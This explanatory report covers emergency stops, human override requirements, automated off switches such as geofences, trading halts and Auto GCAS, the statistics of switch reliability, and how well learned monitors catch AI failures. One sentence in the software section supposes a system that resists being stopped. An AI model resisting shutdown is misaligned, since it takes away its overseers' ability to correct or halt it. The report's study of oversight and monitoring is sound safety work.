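- **Category 0** cuts power to the moving parts at once. The machine may coast, or brakes that need no power may engage.
- **Category 1** keeps the power on while the machine slows down under control, and cuts it once the machine has stopped.
- **Category 2** also stops the machine under control, but leaves the power on afterwards.

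An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, and designers choose between them by assessing the risks. Cutting the power at once (category 0) is simple and does not depend on the software that may have caused the problem. But a heavy rotating drum may coast for a long time without power, when its motor could have braked it in seconds, and a magnetic crane that loses power drops its load. A controlled stop (category 1) avoids these problems, but only if the controller still works, so designers can add a timer that cuts the power after a fixed delay whatever the controller is doing.

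The standard ISO 13850 requires an emergency stop to take priority over a machine's other functions. The machine must stay stopped until someone resets the control by hand, and resetting it must not restart the machine. Under the standard, an emergency stop supplements other protection, such as a fence around a robot, because someone caught in a machine may be unable to reach the button.

The same choice arises with AI systems that are only software. If a program that transfers money between accounts loses power halfway through a transfer, the money may have left one account without reaching the other. A controlled stop would complete or reverse the transfer first. In either case, the stop command needs a route that still works when the program has crashed or is too busy to respond. Stopping a system that had a reason to resist would be harder.

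### What does the AI Act require?

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Besides being able to override and stop a system, overseers must be able to understand its abilities and limitations, detect malfunctions, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias. The developer must build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the organisation that uses it, or both. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

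These provisions cover most of the steps of an override but set no time limit for any step. A stop button that takes ten seconds to work might be adequate for a program that sorts job applications but useless for a fast-moving robot. Developers will have to settle such details through technical standards and their own risk assessments.

An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed these duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems classed as high-risk because of their use, such as in recruitment or credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws, such as toys. Article 14 does not apply directly to cars, which have their own approval rules, but the EU must take the article's requirements into account when it writes future rules for AI in vehicles.

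### What would show that an override works?

A developer can test whether people have enough time to take control, and whether they do, by creating faults without warning and timing the whole response, from the first visible sign of trouble until the system is safe. For a car, this means recording when the driver first touched the brake, whether they avoided the hazard, and whether they kept control afterwards.

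To test an override, the developer should introduce faults after long periods in which nothing goes wrong, and some faults should trigger no alarm. Each participant's first takeover is especially informative, because people respond faster once they have practised. The developer should compare the slowest responses with the time available. If the average driver takes three seconds and the deadline is four, a substantial minority may still be too late.

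Simulators let developers create dangerous situations safely, but their results need checking against real driving. Liang and colleagues used manufacturers' reports of 1,143 takeovers in real cars to calculate an average of 1.14 seconds, less than half the mean in the meta-analysis. The drivers were probably trained testers who expected the automation to fail, so the lower figure may not apply to ordinary owners.

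Override trials, like trials of operational control, should include cases where the system looks wrong but is right, to reveal unnecessary overrides. Engineers need to test the stop control separately, with the software frozen, the network connection lost and the machine under its heaviest load. They should measure how long the machine takes to become safe, since a light on the control panel shows only that the command arrived.

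Once the system is in use, the developer needs evidence that supervisors are still paying attention. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash, but those trips could not show that an operator would notice a rare failure. After the crash, the company put a second operator back in each car and installed cameras that sent an alert when the driver looked away from the road for several seconds. The NTSB said these changes began to address the problem.

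If people are still too slow, the developer can give them more time, as Uber did by lowering its maximum test speed from 45 to 25 mph. At 25 mph, an operator who could see a pedestrian from as far away as the sensors first detected the woman in Tempe would have about nine seconds to start braking, instead of four and a half.

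## How does an automated off switch work?

Slowing a car down gives its operator more time, but nobody could slow a stock exchange enough for a person to check every trade. An automated off switch does not wait for a person at all. It needs:

- a boundary of acceptable behaviour, such as the edge of the area where a drone may fly;
- a detector that measures how close the system is to the boundary;
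- a remedial action that stops the system or makes it safe.

In the University of York post, McDermid says the system has to detect when it is "about to breach" the boundary. Detection and stopping both take time, so a switch triggered only by the breach itself acts too late.

### Why the trigger has to come early

A geofence is a virtual fence around the area where a drone may fly. The drone compares its position with the fence, and brakes, turns back or lands if it gets too close. Suppose that a drone flies straight towards the fence at 15 metres per second. It takes 0.5 seconds to notice that it is too close and another 0.3 seconds to begin braking, and it brakes at 5 metres per second squared. Its estimate of its own position may be wrong by 5 metres. The trigger then has to sit inside the true boundary by at least

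*speed* × (*detection time* + *response time*) + *braking distance* + *position error*,

which is 12 + 22.5 + 5 = 39.5 metres. A strong tailwind would add to this.

Such a margin can take up most of the space. Over a field 100 metres wide, a margin of 39.5 metres on each side leaves the drone a strip of 21 metres. If the drone flies at half the speed, the margin shrinks to about 17 metres and the strip grows to 67. A designer who can't accept a slower drone needs a faster detector, stronger brakes or a bigger field.

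The detector can also stop working. A drone that loses its satellite signal can no longer determine its position relative to the fence, so losing the signal should itself trigger the remedial action. That action also needs to be chosen carefully, because cutting the motors is the surest way to keep a drone from flying off, but the drone could fall on someone below.

### How trading halts work in the United States

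US stock exchanges have two kinds of automatic halt, one for individual shares and one for the whole market. Cboe, which runs several of the exchanges, explains the first kind in its guidance for traders. Each share has a price band around the average price of its trades over the previous five minutes. For most large companies, the band extends 5% above and below that average.

If a large company's share has a reference price of $100, its price band runs from $95 to $105, and exchanges will not carry out trades outside it. If the lowest asking price falls to $95 and stays there for 15 seconds because too few people will buy even at that price, trading in the share pauses for five minutes. Its main exchange then holds an auction to find a new price. If the auction fails, the exchange allows a wider range of prices and tries for another five minutes.

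The 15-second wait keeps brief disturbances from halting trading. One mistaken order may push a share's price to the lower edge of its band, but other traders can buy at that low price and trading continues. The band limits the damage in the meantime.

Market-wide halts, often called circuit breakers, depend on how far the S&P 500 index of large US companies has fallen since the previous day's close. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, made the current thresholds permanent in its *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2022).

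| Halt | Measured against | Trigger | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price band, large companies | Average of the last five minutes | 5% either way | No trades outside the band; five-minute pause after 15 seconds at its edge |
| Price band, most other shares | Average of the last five minutes | 10% either way | The same |
| Market-wide, level 1 | Previous day's close | 7% fall | 15-minute halt |
| Market-wide, level 2 | Previous day's close | 13% fall | 15-minute halt |
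| Market-wide, level 3 | Previous day's close | 20% fall | Halt for the rest of the day |

The bands in the table are for shares priced above $3. Cheaper shares have wider bands, and some bands double in the last 25 minutes of the day. Levels 1 and 2 do not halt trading from 3:25 p.m. onwards.

The bands catch sudden moves, such as those caused by errors, but let a share move gradually to a new price. If a share falls steadily by 1% a minute, its average over the last five minutes is only about 2.5% above its current price. It might never reach the edge of a 5% band, even though it would lose 45% of its value in an hour. The market-wide halt measures the total fall since the day before, so it would catch a slow fall if enough companies' shares fell together.

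Regulators have had to change the threshold for a market-wide trading halt several times. The first, introduced in 1988 after the crash of October 1987, was a fall of a fixed number of points on the Dow Jones index. Points are a poor unit because the same point drop becomes less serious as the index rises. The 350-point drop that triggered the first halt, in October 1997, was only 4.5% of the index. The SEC then approved a lowest threshold of 10%, which turned out to be rather high. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, the market fell 9% and rebounded without triggering a halt. The present lowest threshold of 7% dates from 2012.

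Those thresholds first halted trading in March 2020, when the pandemic caused four halts in eight trading days. On 16 March the index crossed the 7% line one second after the market opened. The market had rehearsed its halts, and more than 9,000 shares and funds stopped trading promptly. But the remedial action did not reach every part of the system at once, and the SEC notes that exchanges had to cancel about 5,000 options trades reported after the halts had begun.

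### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, one of its programs malfunctioned and sent millions of unwanted orders into the market for 45 minutes. According to the SEC's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the program made over four million trades in 154 stocks while processing 212 customer orders. Knight ended up having bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not have, and it lost more than $460 million.

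The cause was an update in which a technician copied new code to only seven of Knight's eight order-routing servers. The eighth still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new orders happened to activate it. The old code was meant to stop sending orders once it had bought or sold enough shares, but in 2005 Knight had moved the function that counted the shares and never retested the code.

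Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but the limit was not connected to the program sending the orders. At that morning's average rate of roughly $2.5 million a second, an automatic stop set at that limit would have triggered within the first second.

Knight relied instead on people watching a screen. The monitoring tool fell behind when trading was heavy and did not display the limits, so its users had to remember them. Staff had received 97 automatic emails about the error before the market opened, but Knight had not designed these as alerts and nobody acted on them. Engineers then tried to fix the problem while the system was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked correctly, which activated the old code there as well.

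The missing detector could have been simple. The SEC suggests comparing the orders that left the program with the orders that entered it, and another part of Knight's system had already recorded that the customers' orders were complete. A detector based only on share prices would have been a poor substitute. Knight's trades contributed to price moves of more than 5% in only 75 of the 154 stocks, so it would probably have missed many of the others.

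### 24 August 2015

Three years later the US market had many automatic stops, and on the morning of 24 August 2015 they triggered too often. Prices fell steeply as trading opened, and 1,278 halts followed, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Of these, 1,058 were in exchange-traded products, mostly funds that hold a basket of shares and trade like a share. Many funds paused, reopened at a bad price and paused again. The SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017) covers 462 funds, of which 50 paused more than four times and one paused 11 times.

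Part of the trouble was that the New York Stock Exchange opened many of its listed shares late. Traders usually value a fund by adding up the prices of the shares it holds, and many of those shares did not yet have a price on their main exchange. This can't be the whole explanation, because the price of a fund that follows the Nasdaq 100 index also swung wildly, even though all Nasdaq's shares had opened on time.

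The late openings had the opposite effect on the market-wide halt. According to the SEC staff's summary, reprinted in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, the S&P 500 index used the previous Friday's closing prices for stocks that had not yet started trading on their main exchange. The index therefore showed a fall of at most 5.2%, while the largest fund that tracks it fell 7.8%. With up-to-date prices, the index would probably have fallen more than 7%, which would have halted the whole market. It isn't clear that a halt would have helped. The fund reached its lowest price by 9:35 and was back above its opening price by 9:40, so a halt might have frozen the market near its lowest point for 15 minutes.

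The SEC's *Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2019) describes how the exchanges kept the halts but changed how they are triggered and how trading restarts. Inaccurate reference prices had been causing some pauses, and the number of pauses dropped significantly once the exchanges calculated those prices differently. Since November 2017, other exchanges have generally had to wait for a share's main exchange to hold its reopening auction before they resume trading. The exchanges also stopped doubling the width of the price bands for the first 15 minutes of the day. Under the old rule, the bands narrowed at 9:45 and triggered pauses or near-pauses in shares whose traders had not yet adjusted their prices. Over 21% of all pauses and near-pauses came in the next five minutes.

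### China, January 2016

China introduced a market-wide halt on 1 January 2016. If the CSI 300 share index moved 5% from the previous close, trading stopped for 15 minutes, and if it moved 7%, trading stopped for the day. *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, by Jian, Zhu and colleagues, describes the halts on 4 and 7 January. On 4 January, the first trading day, the index had fallen 5% by 1:12 p.m. After the market reopened, the index took less than seven minutes to reach a 7% fall. On 7 January, the first halt came at 9:42 a.m. and the second at 9:58, so investors could trade for about 13 minutes that day.

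The regulator suspended the rule that evening, after four trading days. It said the halts had amplified the market's swings, according to BOFIT (2016), a research institute of the Bank of Finland.

China's two thresholds were only two percentage points apart, whereas the first two in the US are six points apart and the second triggers only another short halt. When trading resumed in China, investors who still wanted to sell could see that a small further drop would close the market until the next day, so it made sense for them to sell immediately.

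### Does an approaching halt speed up selling?

Economists call this the magnet effect. Jian and colleagues trace the idea to a 1994 paper by Avanidhar Subrahmanyam. An investor who planned to sell gradually sees that the index is close to the trigger and sells everything at once, to avoid being unable to sell during a halt. Others do the same, and together they cause a halt that might not otherwise have happened.

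The magnet effect is hard to test, because a market near the trigger is already in trouble and people may be selling for other reasons. Jian and colleagues therefore compared the four days on which China's halt rule was in force with an earlier period when there was no such rule but the index fell far enough to have triggered a halt. As the index approached the trigger under the rule, prices became more likely to jump suddenly, but they did not become more likely to fall from one moment to the next, and their ordinary volatility stayed the same. In the earlier period, closeness to the same level made no difference to the jumps. This supports a limited magnet effect, though the evidence comes from a rule that lasted only four days.

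In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) model a market with a circuit breaker mathematically. Volatility in the model rises drastically as the trigger gets closer, which makes a halt more likely, and they report that market data support this. The World Federation of Exchanges examined the four US halts of March 2020 and reached the opposite conclusion, finding that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before them. The federation represents the exchanges that operate such halts, so it has an interest in the answer.

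These findings may be compatible, because US investors in March 2020 risked only a 15-minute wait, which gave them little reason to panic, while Chinese investors risked being unable to trade for the rest of the day. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation directly.

It is also uncertain whether halts calm a market once they begin. A group of exchanges and trading firms concluded in the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) that the March 2020 halts appeared to have reduced volatility without doing harm. The SEC agreed that the halts did not appear to have done harm but considered the evidence of a calming effect inconclusive. The evidence for price bands is somewhat better. SEC economists Hughes, Ritter and Zhang (2017), in *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan and Extraordinary Transitory Volatility*, found that large, short-lived price swings were rarer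 under the bands than when individual shares had no automatic limits.

The magnet effect depends on people who know where the trigger is and gain by acting before it trips, so it does not arise with a drone on a fixed route, which does not speed up as it nears a fence.

### Handing over to a simpler controller

An automated switch can also disable one part of a machine and let a simpler part take over. A well-known example is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. Normally, a complex controller runs the machine, performing well but being hard to verify. The backup is a simple controller that engineers can verify thoroughly. A third component monitors the machine and switches to the backup while the machine can still recover.

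A neural network might fly the earlier drone quickly through a wood, while the simple controller can only brake and hover. From 15 metres per second, the simple controller needs 22.5 metres to stop, plus 12 metres for the delays, so it has to take over while the nearest tree in the drone's path is at least 34.5 metres away. In a dense wood, the network would hardly ever be in control, so the design is useful only where the simple controller's abilities suit the surroundings.

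With this design, engineers have to prove that the simple controller, the switching component and the sensors those two parts rely on will work, but not that the neural network is safe. In *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, Hobbs and Li (2023) call the broader family of such designs "run time assurance". In some of them, the monitor merely adjusts a dangerous command, for example by reducing the thrust. Hobbs and Li consider run time assurance the most likely route to certifying advanced controllers in the near term, until engineers can prove how neural networks will behave.

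### Auto GCAS

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), in service on F-16 fighters since 2014, uses the same arrangement with a human pilot in place of the complex controller. If it calculates that the aircraft is about to hit the ground, it takes control, rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g. Pilots can fly into the ground because they are disoriented or unconscious, and an unconscious pilot is unlikely to respond to an alarm.

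Its designers ranked its requirements in this order:

1. do no harm;
2. do not interfere;
3. prevent collisions.

Auto GCAS is designed to prevent collisions, but collision prevention ranks last among its priorities. A system that ranked it first would pull up at the slightest sign of danger and would be useless to pilots who have to fly low. Auto GCAS therefore waits until after a human pilot would have pulled up, so that it does not interfere with a pilot who is going to act.

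By a rough calculation, an aircraft diving at 30 degrees at 200 metres per second loses about 130 metres of height in a 5g pull-up before it is level. If the system needs 1.5 seconds to react and roll the wings level, the aircraft loses another 150 metres, so the last possible moment to intervene is about 280 metres above the ground. Each second of extra margin would raise the trigger by 100 metres, and pilots would experience many more interventions they did not need.

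Hobbs and Li credit the system with saving 13 pilots in 12 F-16s as of 2023, presumably because one of the jets was a two-seat version. These are unusually good figures for an off switch, since the benefit of most safety devices is hard to count. They come from a system that contains no machine learning, took more than three decades of research, and measures something well defined, because the ground does not move.

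Hobbs and Li list six design principles that contribute to the system's safety, including that it should not step in so often that it gets in the pilot's way. In one study, a pilot predicted that pilots would probably turn such a system off if it made a single mistake.

### When is an automated off switch unsuitable?

An automated off switch is unsuitable where stopping the system would cause harm, as with a hospital ventilator or a car in the fast lane. The car needs a way to reach a minimal risk state instead.

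It may also be impossible to tell in time whether the system has crossed the boundary. A simple device can check price, height or position. But if a bank's lending program discriminates against some applicants, this may show only in the statistics of thousands of decisions, by which time the bank has already turned people away. The same difficulty arises when a recommender system slowly makes some of its users miserable, which no device can measure.

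In other cases the boundary is clear, but detecting when it is crossed requires AI. A self-driving car should keep its distance from other vehicles, and a guard can enforce this only if it can locate them. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that such a guard usually depends on machine learning too, so it may share the weaknesses of the system it checks. They suggest making the guard's perception as different as possible from the main system's, and backing it up with simpler guards that need no AI. This reduces the problem, but a developer still has to show that the guard and the main system won't both miss the same vehicle.

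False alarms can make a switch useless even if each one is harmless. Suppose a detector on a factory robot checks for danger once a second and raises a false alarm in one check in a million. In an eight-hour shift it makes 28,800 checks, so it stops the robot for no reason about once in 35 shifts. If a real danger arises once in 10,000 shifts, the workers will see nearly 290 false alarms for each real danger, and somebody will be tempted to disconnect the detector. Delaying the response, as Uber's test car did in Tempe, isn't a safe way to deal with false alarms. Calculating how reliable a switch has to be takes more work than this example.

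The last difficulty McDermid raises is that a system may keep learning while in use. How much this matters depends on what the detector measures. A limit on height or position remains valid however the system changes, and so does a cap on what an AI agent may spend. But a detector that compares the system's behaviour with what used to be normal will go out of date. It may flag useful new behaviour as a fault, or adjust to a slow drift towards danger and miss it.

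Even a fixed boundary needs to be rechecked when the system changes, because the margin inside it depends on assumptions about the system. If the drone in the first example learns to fly at 20 metres per second instead of 15, it needs 61 metres to be sure of stopping inside the fence, and the old margin of 39.5 metres would let it fly through. The developer can prevent this by having the guard also enforce a speed limit or recalculate the margin from the drone's actual speed.

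## How can an automated off switch be shown to be reliable enough?

In the University of York post, McDermid asks developers to show that an automated off switch will detect trouble reliably and in time in every scenario of use. Nobody can test every scenario, so engineers estimate the switch's probability of failure on demand, the chance that it fails when needed. If a factory robot creates a danger once in 10,000 shifts and its detector misses one danger in 1,000, the robot will keep moving despite a danger about once in 10 million shifts.

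IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels (SILs). Each level sets one range of acceptable failure rates for mechanisms that rarely have to act, such as most off switches, and another for those that act often or all the time. The instrument maker PR electronics lists the ranges as follows.

| Level | Failures per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
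|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

For parts that break, reliability depends on how often somebody checks them. Suppose a sensor breaks once in a million hours and nobody notices until the yearly inspection. It then stays broken for an average of half a year, or 4,380 hours, so the chance that it is broken when a danger arises is about 0.004, which is in the SIL 2 range. Monthly inspections reduce this to about 0.0004, which is in the SIL 3 range.

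Inspections find broken parts but not design mistakes. Ladkin (2015) points out in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* that the standard sets no such numbers for software by itself, because it classifies software failures as systematic rather than random. A developer who wants a number for the software has to get it another way, most obviously by testing.

### How much can testing prove?

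Suppose a switch fails on a fraction *p* of demands. The chance that it passes *n* independent tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If it does pass them all, and this chance is no more than 5%, the developer can reject *p*, and anything higher, at 95% confidence. The number of tests has to satisfy

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or roughly *n* ≥ 3 ÷ *p*.

Showing with 95% confidence that the probability of failure is below 0.001 takes about 3,000 tests without a failure, and showing that it is below 0.0001 takes about 30,000. For 99% confidence, the numbers rise to about 4,600 and 46,000. If each test takes a minute and a machine can run them, 30,000 tests take three weeks, so testing can support fairly strong claims. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has published a study that used statistical testing to estimate how often a digital control system at a test reactor would fail on demand.

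Real demands on an off switch are usually too rare to show that it is reliable. The US market-wide trading halt worked four times in March 2020, but by the same calculation, four successes rule out only failure probabilities above 53%.

The tests also have to resemble the demands that the switch will face. A drone maker who flies at the fence 3,000 times on a calm afternoon learns very little about wind. Ladkin adds that the testers must detect every failure, and that the software should start each test from the same state, so that earlier tests don't affect later ones. He gives two examples of how easily these conditions break down:

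- Some critical software has a maintenance mode, which a particular combination of inputs switches on and in which the software stops doing its normal job. Its operating records may be flawless because that combination never came up. In a new setting where it does come up now and then, the software will fail.
- A developer assured a team of assessors that its software did not depend on GPS. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working properly.

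Salako (2022) warns in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* that ignoring even slight correlations between failures in tests can, in the worst case, produce dangerously optimistic reliability claims.

### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation regulators require catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that none is expected in the operating life of an aircraft type. Bloomfield and Rushby convert this into about one failure in a billion hours. To show this with 95% confidence, a developer would need three billion hours of testing without a failure, which is about 340,000 years, or 340 years with 1,000 copies running day and night. Bloomfield and Rushby use a weaker criterion, under which a system that has run for *n* hours without failure has a 50% chance of running for another *n*. Testing to that criterion would still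 take more than a century with 1,000 copies.

Yet regulators do certify aircraft, and the safety record suggests they are right to. They can do so because engineers examine the software's design and how it was built, as well as testing it. That examination gives them grounds to believe that the software contains few faults or none. Nuclear regulators take the same view in their common position, which the UK's ONR publishes. They describe it as widely accepted that assessors cannot limit themselves to verifying and testing the finished code.

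### What does prior confidence add?

Suppose engineers have studied a switch and are 90% sure that it has no faults, and it then passes 1,000 tests. They don't know how often it would fail if it did have a fault, and their estimate of its reliability depends heavily on what they assume about that. Conservative Bayesian inference considers every assumption that fits what the engineers do believe and uses the most pessimistic result, as *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) explains.

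In this example the most pessimistic assumption is a fault that causes about one failure in 1,000 demands. A more active fault would probably have shown up in the tests, and a much less active one would do little harm. A fault of this kind has a 37% chance of escaping 1,000 tests. The probability that the switch has it, given that the tests found nothing, is

(0.1 × 0.37) ÷ (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.37) ≈ 0.039.

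The chance of failure on the next demand is therefore at most 0.039 × 0.001, or about 1 in 25,000. Without the prior confidence, the same 1,000 tests would rule out only failure probabilities above about 1 in 330.

Bloomfield and Rushby give the rule of thumb that, with strong prior confidence, *n* hours without failure support a claim about the next 10*n* hours. A new aircraft type might fly 100,000 hours in its first year, so 10,000 hours of testing would be enough to begin with, and each year's experience would then support a claim about the next year. Philip Koopman, the self-driving safety expert, objects to this "bootstrapping" if it rests on tests and experience alone, but Bloomfield and Rushby report that he accepts it where there is justified prior confidence. They also concede his point that early users bear more risk than later ones.

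All of this depends on the 90%, which has to come from the engineers' understanding of the design, and no statistical method can supply that understanding. Researchers are still working on how to be cautious about such beliefs. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derive worst-case predictions across collections of starting assumptions.

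### Should people trust the AI or the guard?

Engineers usually cannot show that a machine learning system is free of faults. A neural network's behaviour comes from training on examples, and engineers cannot establish that it has no faults by inspecting its millions of numerical weights. This is why Bloomfield and Rushby, in the June 2025 revision of their report, prefer to rely on a simple guard.

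Bloomfield and Rushby use an example from Koopman to show why a long record of testing and repair may not make the AI reliable enough. Two systems each suffer a serious failure once in a million demands. The first has 100 faults, each causing a failure once in 100 million demands. The second has 100,000 faults, each causing a failure once in 100 billion demands. After a billion demands, the first system's developer will have seen practically all its faults and can have fixed them, while the second's will have seen only 1%. Bloomfield and Rushby suspect that AI systems are more like the second.

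A simple guard also fits established practice. ONR's guide for its inspectors recommends that safety systems avoid complexity, reveal their own faults as they occur and fail safely. A watchdog device helps by forcing a safety action if it stops detecting that the system is working correctly. If the computer crashes, the result is then an unnecessary shutdown rather than a missed danger.

The alternative is to seek assurance for the AI component itself, which Bloomfield and Rushby call the "trustworthiness" perspective. Its supporters would write down what the AI must perceive and what could go wrong, collect training data that covers all of it, then train, test and restrict the AI carefully.

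The best argument for this approach is that a guard simple enough to prove correct may be too crude to be useful. A radar connected to an emergency brake can stop a car before it hits something ahead, but accidents take many other forms, and a US study of 5.9 million of them used 37 categories. In tests by the American Automobile Association, current emergency braking systems helped somewhat against rear-end collisions and not at all against sideways collisions at intersections. More sophisticated perception could detect more dangers and detect them sooner, so the car could slow down gently instead of braking hard. A crude guard also restricts even a good driver, because the car has to avoid safe manoeuvres that would trigger the guard.

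Bloomfield and Rushby accept much of this and say that many systems need both approaches. The argument shows that the AI has to be good, but not that anyone can demonstrate how good it is. So far, methods that guarantee a network's answer won't change when its input changes slightly work only for relatively simple networks, and a network with this guarantee can still be wrong. Improving the AI is still worthwhile, because an AI that creates fewer dangerous situations needs the guard less often.

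### The Littlewood–Rushby bound

*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) examines how much reliability a developer can claim for a complex system combined with a simple guard. Littlewood and Rushby took up this problem because one of them had worked on the safety assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Sizewell B has two protection systems, or "channels", and either can shut down the reactor. The main channel has about 100,000 lines of software and was required to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. The other channel is hard-wired and much simpler.

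Multiplying the failure rates of two complex channels gives the rate at which both fail together only if their failures are independent, and experiments with separately developed programs have shown that developers can't assume this. Some demands are harder than others, and they tend to be hard for both channels. Suppose 1% of demands are hard, and each channel fails on a tenth of these and never on the rest. Each channel then fails once in 1,000 demands. Multiplying these rates would give one joint failure in a million demands, but both channels fail together on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 of demands, which is one in 10,000, or 100 times as often.

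Littlewood and Rushby avoid the problem by asking a different thing of the simple channel, which acts as the guard. Instead of its failure probability, they use the probability that it contains any fault that could ever make it fail:

*chance that the system fails on a demand* ≤ *p*(main channel fails) × *p*(guard is not fault-free).

The reasoning has three steps:

1. A fault-free guard never fails, so the system can fail only if the main channel fails on that demand and the guard has a fault.
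2. To be cautious, assume that a guard with a fault fails every time the main channel does.
3. Whether the guard has a fault doesn't vary from one demand to the next. A hard demand makes the main channel more likely to fail but can't make the guard more likely to contain a fault, so multiplying is legitimate.

The bound assumes that each channel can make the system safe on its own and that the two share almost no machinery. "Fault-free" has to mean that the guard never violates the critical safety requirement, so a guard that follows its specification exactly still has a fault if the specification is wrong.

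There is one more difficulty, which is that nobody knows the two probabilities for certain. If the main channel fails in testing because somebody misunderstood the requirements, assessors should start to doubt the guard as well. Littlewood and Rushby handle this by adding a term *C* for the probability of a problem common to both channels. In their example, *C* is 1 in 100,000, the main channel fails once in 1,000 demands, and the guard has a 1 in 100 chance of containing a fault. The system's failure probability is then at most about

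0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00002,

or 1 in 50,000. Neither channel needs extraordinary evidence, since 3,000 tests would support the first figure and the second only requires 99% confidence in a simple device. However, if the engineers improved both figures to 1 in 10,000, the product would drop to 1 in 100 million while the total stayed at about 1 in 100,000, because of *C*.

An Airbus A340 flight from Hong Kong to London in February 2005 shows what *C* stands for. Two of the aircraft's engines stopped because the tanks that fed them had run dry, though other tanks held plenty of fuel. A fault in the computer that moved fuel between tanks kept its commands from reaching the pumps. An independent device monitored the fuel level, but because of a mistake in the requirements, the aircraft's warning computer ignored the device's alarm unless both fuel computers had failed, and by the designers'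 criteria they had not.

The guard's 1 in 100 is probably the least well-supported number in the calculation. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that formal proof and extensive analysis could justify values between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000, but they admit there is no experience of assessing such probabilities. In *Modeling the probability of failure on demand*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues require only a "quasi-perfect" guard, whose chance of failing is too small to matter in practice.

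### What if the guard needs machine learning?

The bound is of little use for a guard that has to recognise pedestrians. Nobody can plausibly claim that a learned perception system is free of faults, so the probability that it has one is practically 1. The bound then equals the main channel's failure probability, as if there were no guard. The guard probably helps, but how much depends on how often it and the main channel miss the same things. Bloomfield and Rushby say there is no feasible way to validate that the two fail independently.

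A case that is hard for one system is also likely to be hard for the other. In San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw the victim under the wheels of a Cruise robotaxi, which dragged the person several yards. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that any test set would have included such an event. Two perception systems from different companies, with different sensors, might both have failed to interpret it correctly.

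Sometimes a designer can change the task so that the guard needs no machine learning. A shuttle bus on its own fenced track doesn't have to tell pedestrians from lamp posts. If an AI system produces a schedule or program code, conventional software can often check the result without perceiving anything. Bloomfield and Rushby also propose giving one car several simple guards, each for narrow conditions, such as radar with emergency braking for dense traffic and cameras with speed control for a motorway. Another component then has to recognise which conditions apply, and it must itself be shown to be reliable. A guard for a car in a busy city seems to need some learned perception.

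### How well do learned monitors perform?

Results from 2025 and 2026 suggest that learned monitors are useful but far from the reliability engineers expect of a last line of defence. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, built a monitor that flags images in which a widely used object detector has probably missed a person. Without the monitor, the detector found 64.3% of the people in a standard set of photographs. With the monitor set to a 5% false-alarm rate, the detector found 84.5% of the people in the images the monitor accepted, so it still missed about one in six.

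In rain, snow and fog, the monitor raised the share only from 66.1% to 71.4%. Across six unfamiliar kinds of image, the share rose from 29.1% to 34.2%. The paper's conclusion gives a figure of about 85% for unfamiliar images too, which contradicts its own results. A car seldom has to interpret five of the six kinds, such as cartoons and tattoos, but the bad-weather result is relevant to driving and isn't reassuring.

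Other results look better, but their samples are small. In *Taming Silent Failures* (2025), a monitor caught 29 of 31 failures of an AI perception system and raised no false alarms in 100 normal scenarios. With so few failures, the true miss rate could be as high as 19% at 95% confidence, but even SIL 1 requires less than 10%.

*Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) tested monitors for simulated robots that keep learning after deployment. The monitors raised false alarms in 8% to 9% of successful attempts, but in 19% to 37% when conditions drifted in a way that made failures common. On one set of tasks, a monitor that updated its threshold only after successes flagged 94% of failing attempts before they ended. A version that updated its threshold after every attempt flagged 29%, because the threshold had adjusted to failures as if they were normal.

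An alarm at the end of a failed attempt is also too late to be much use. On another set of tasks, the monitor flagged only 48% of failures early, meaning before the earliest time the robot could have finished the task. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) concludes that no single monitoring method detects every failure. A robot that picks up the wrong cup, for instance, may set off no alarm because all its components are working. The survey also concludes that developers should judge monitors by their warning time and the downsides of intervening, as well as by misses and false alarms.

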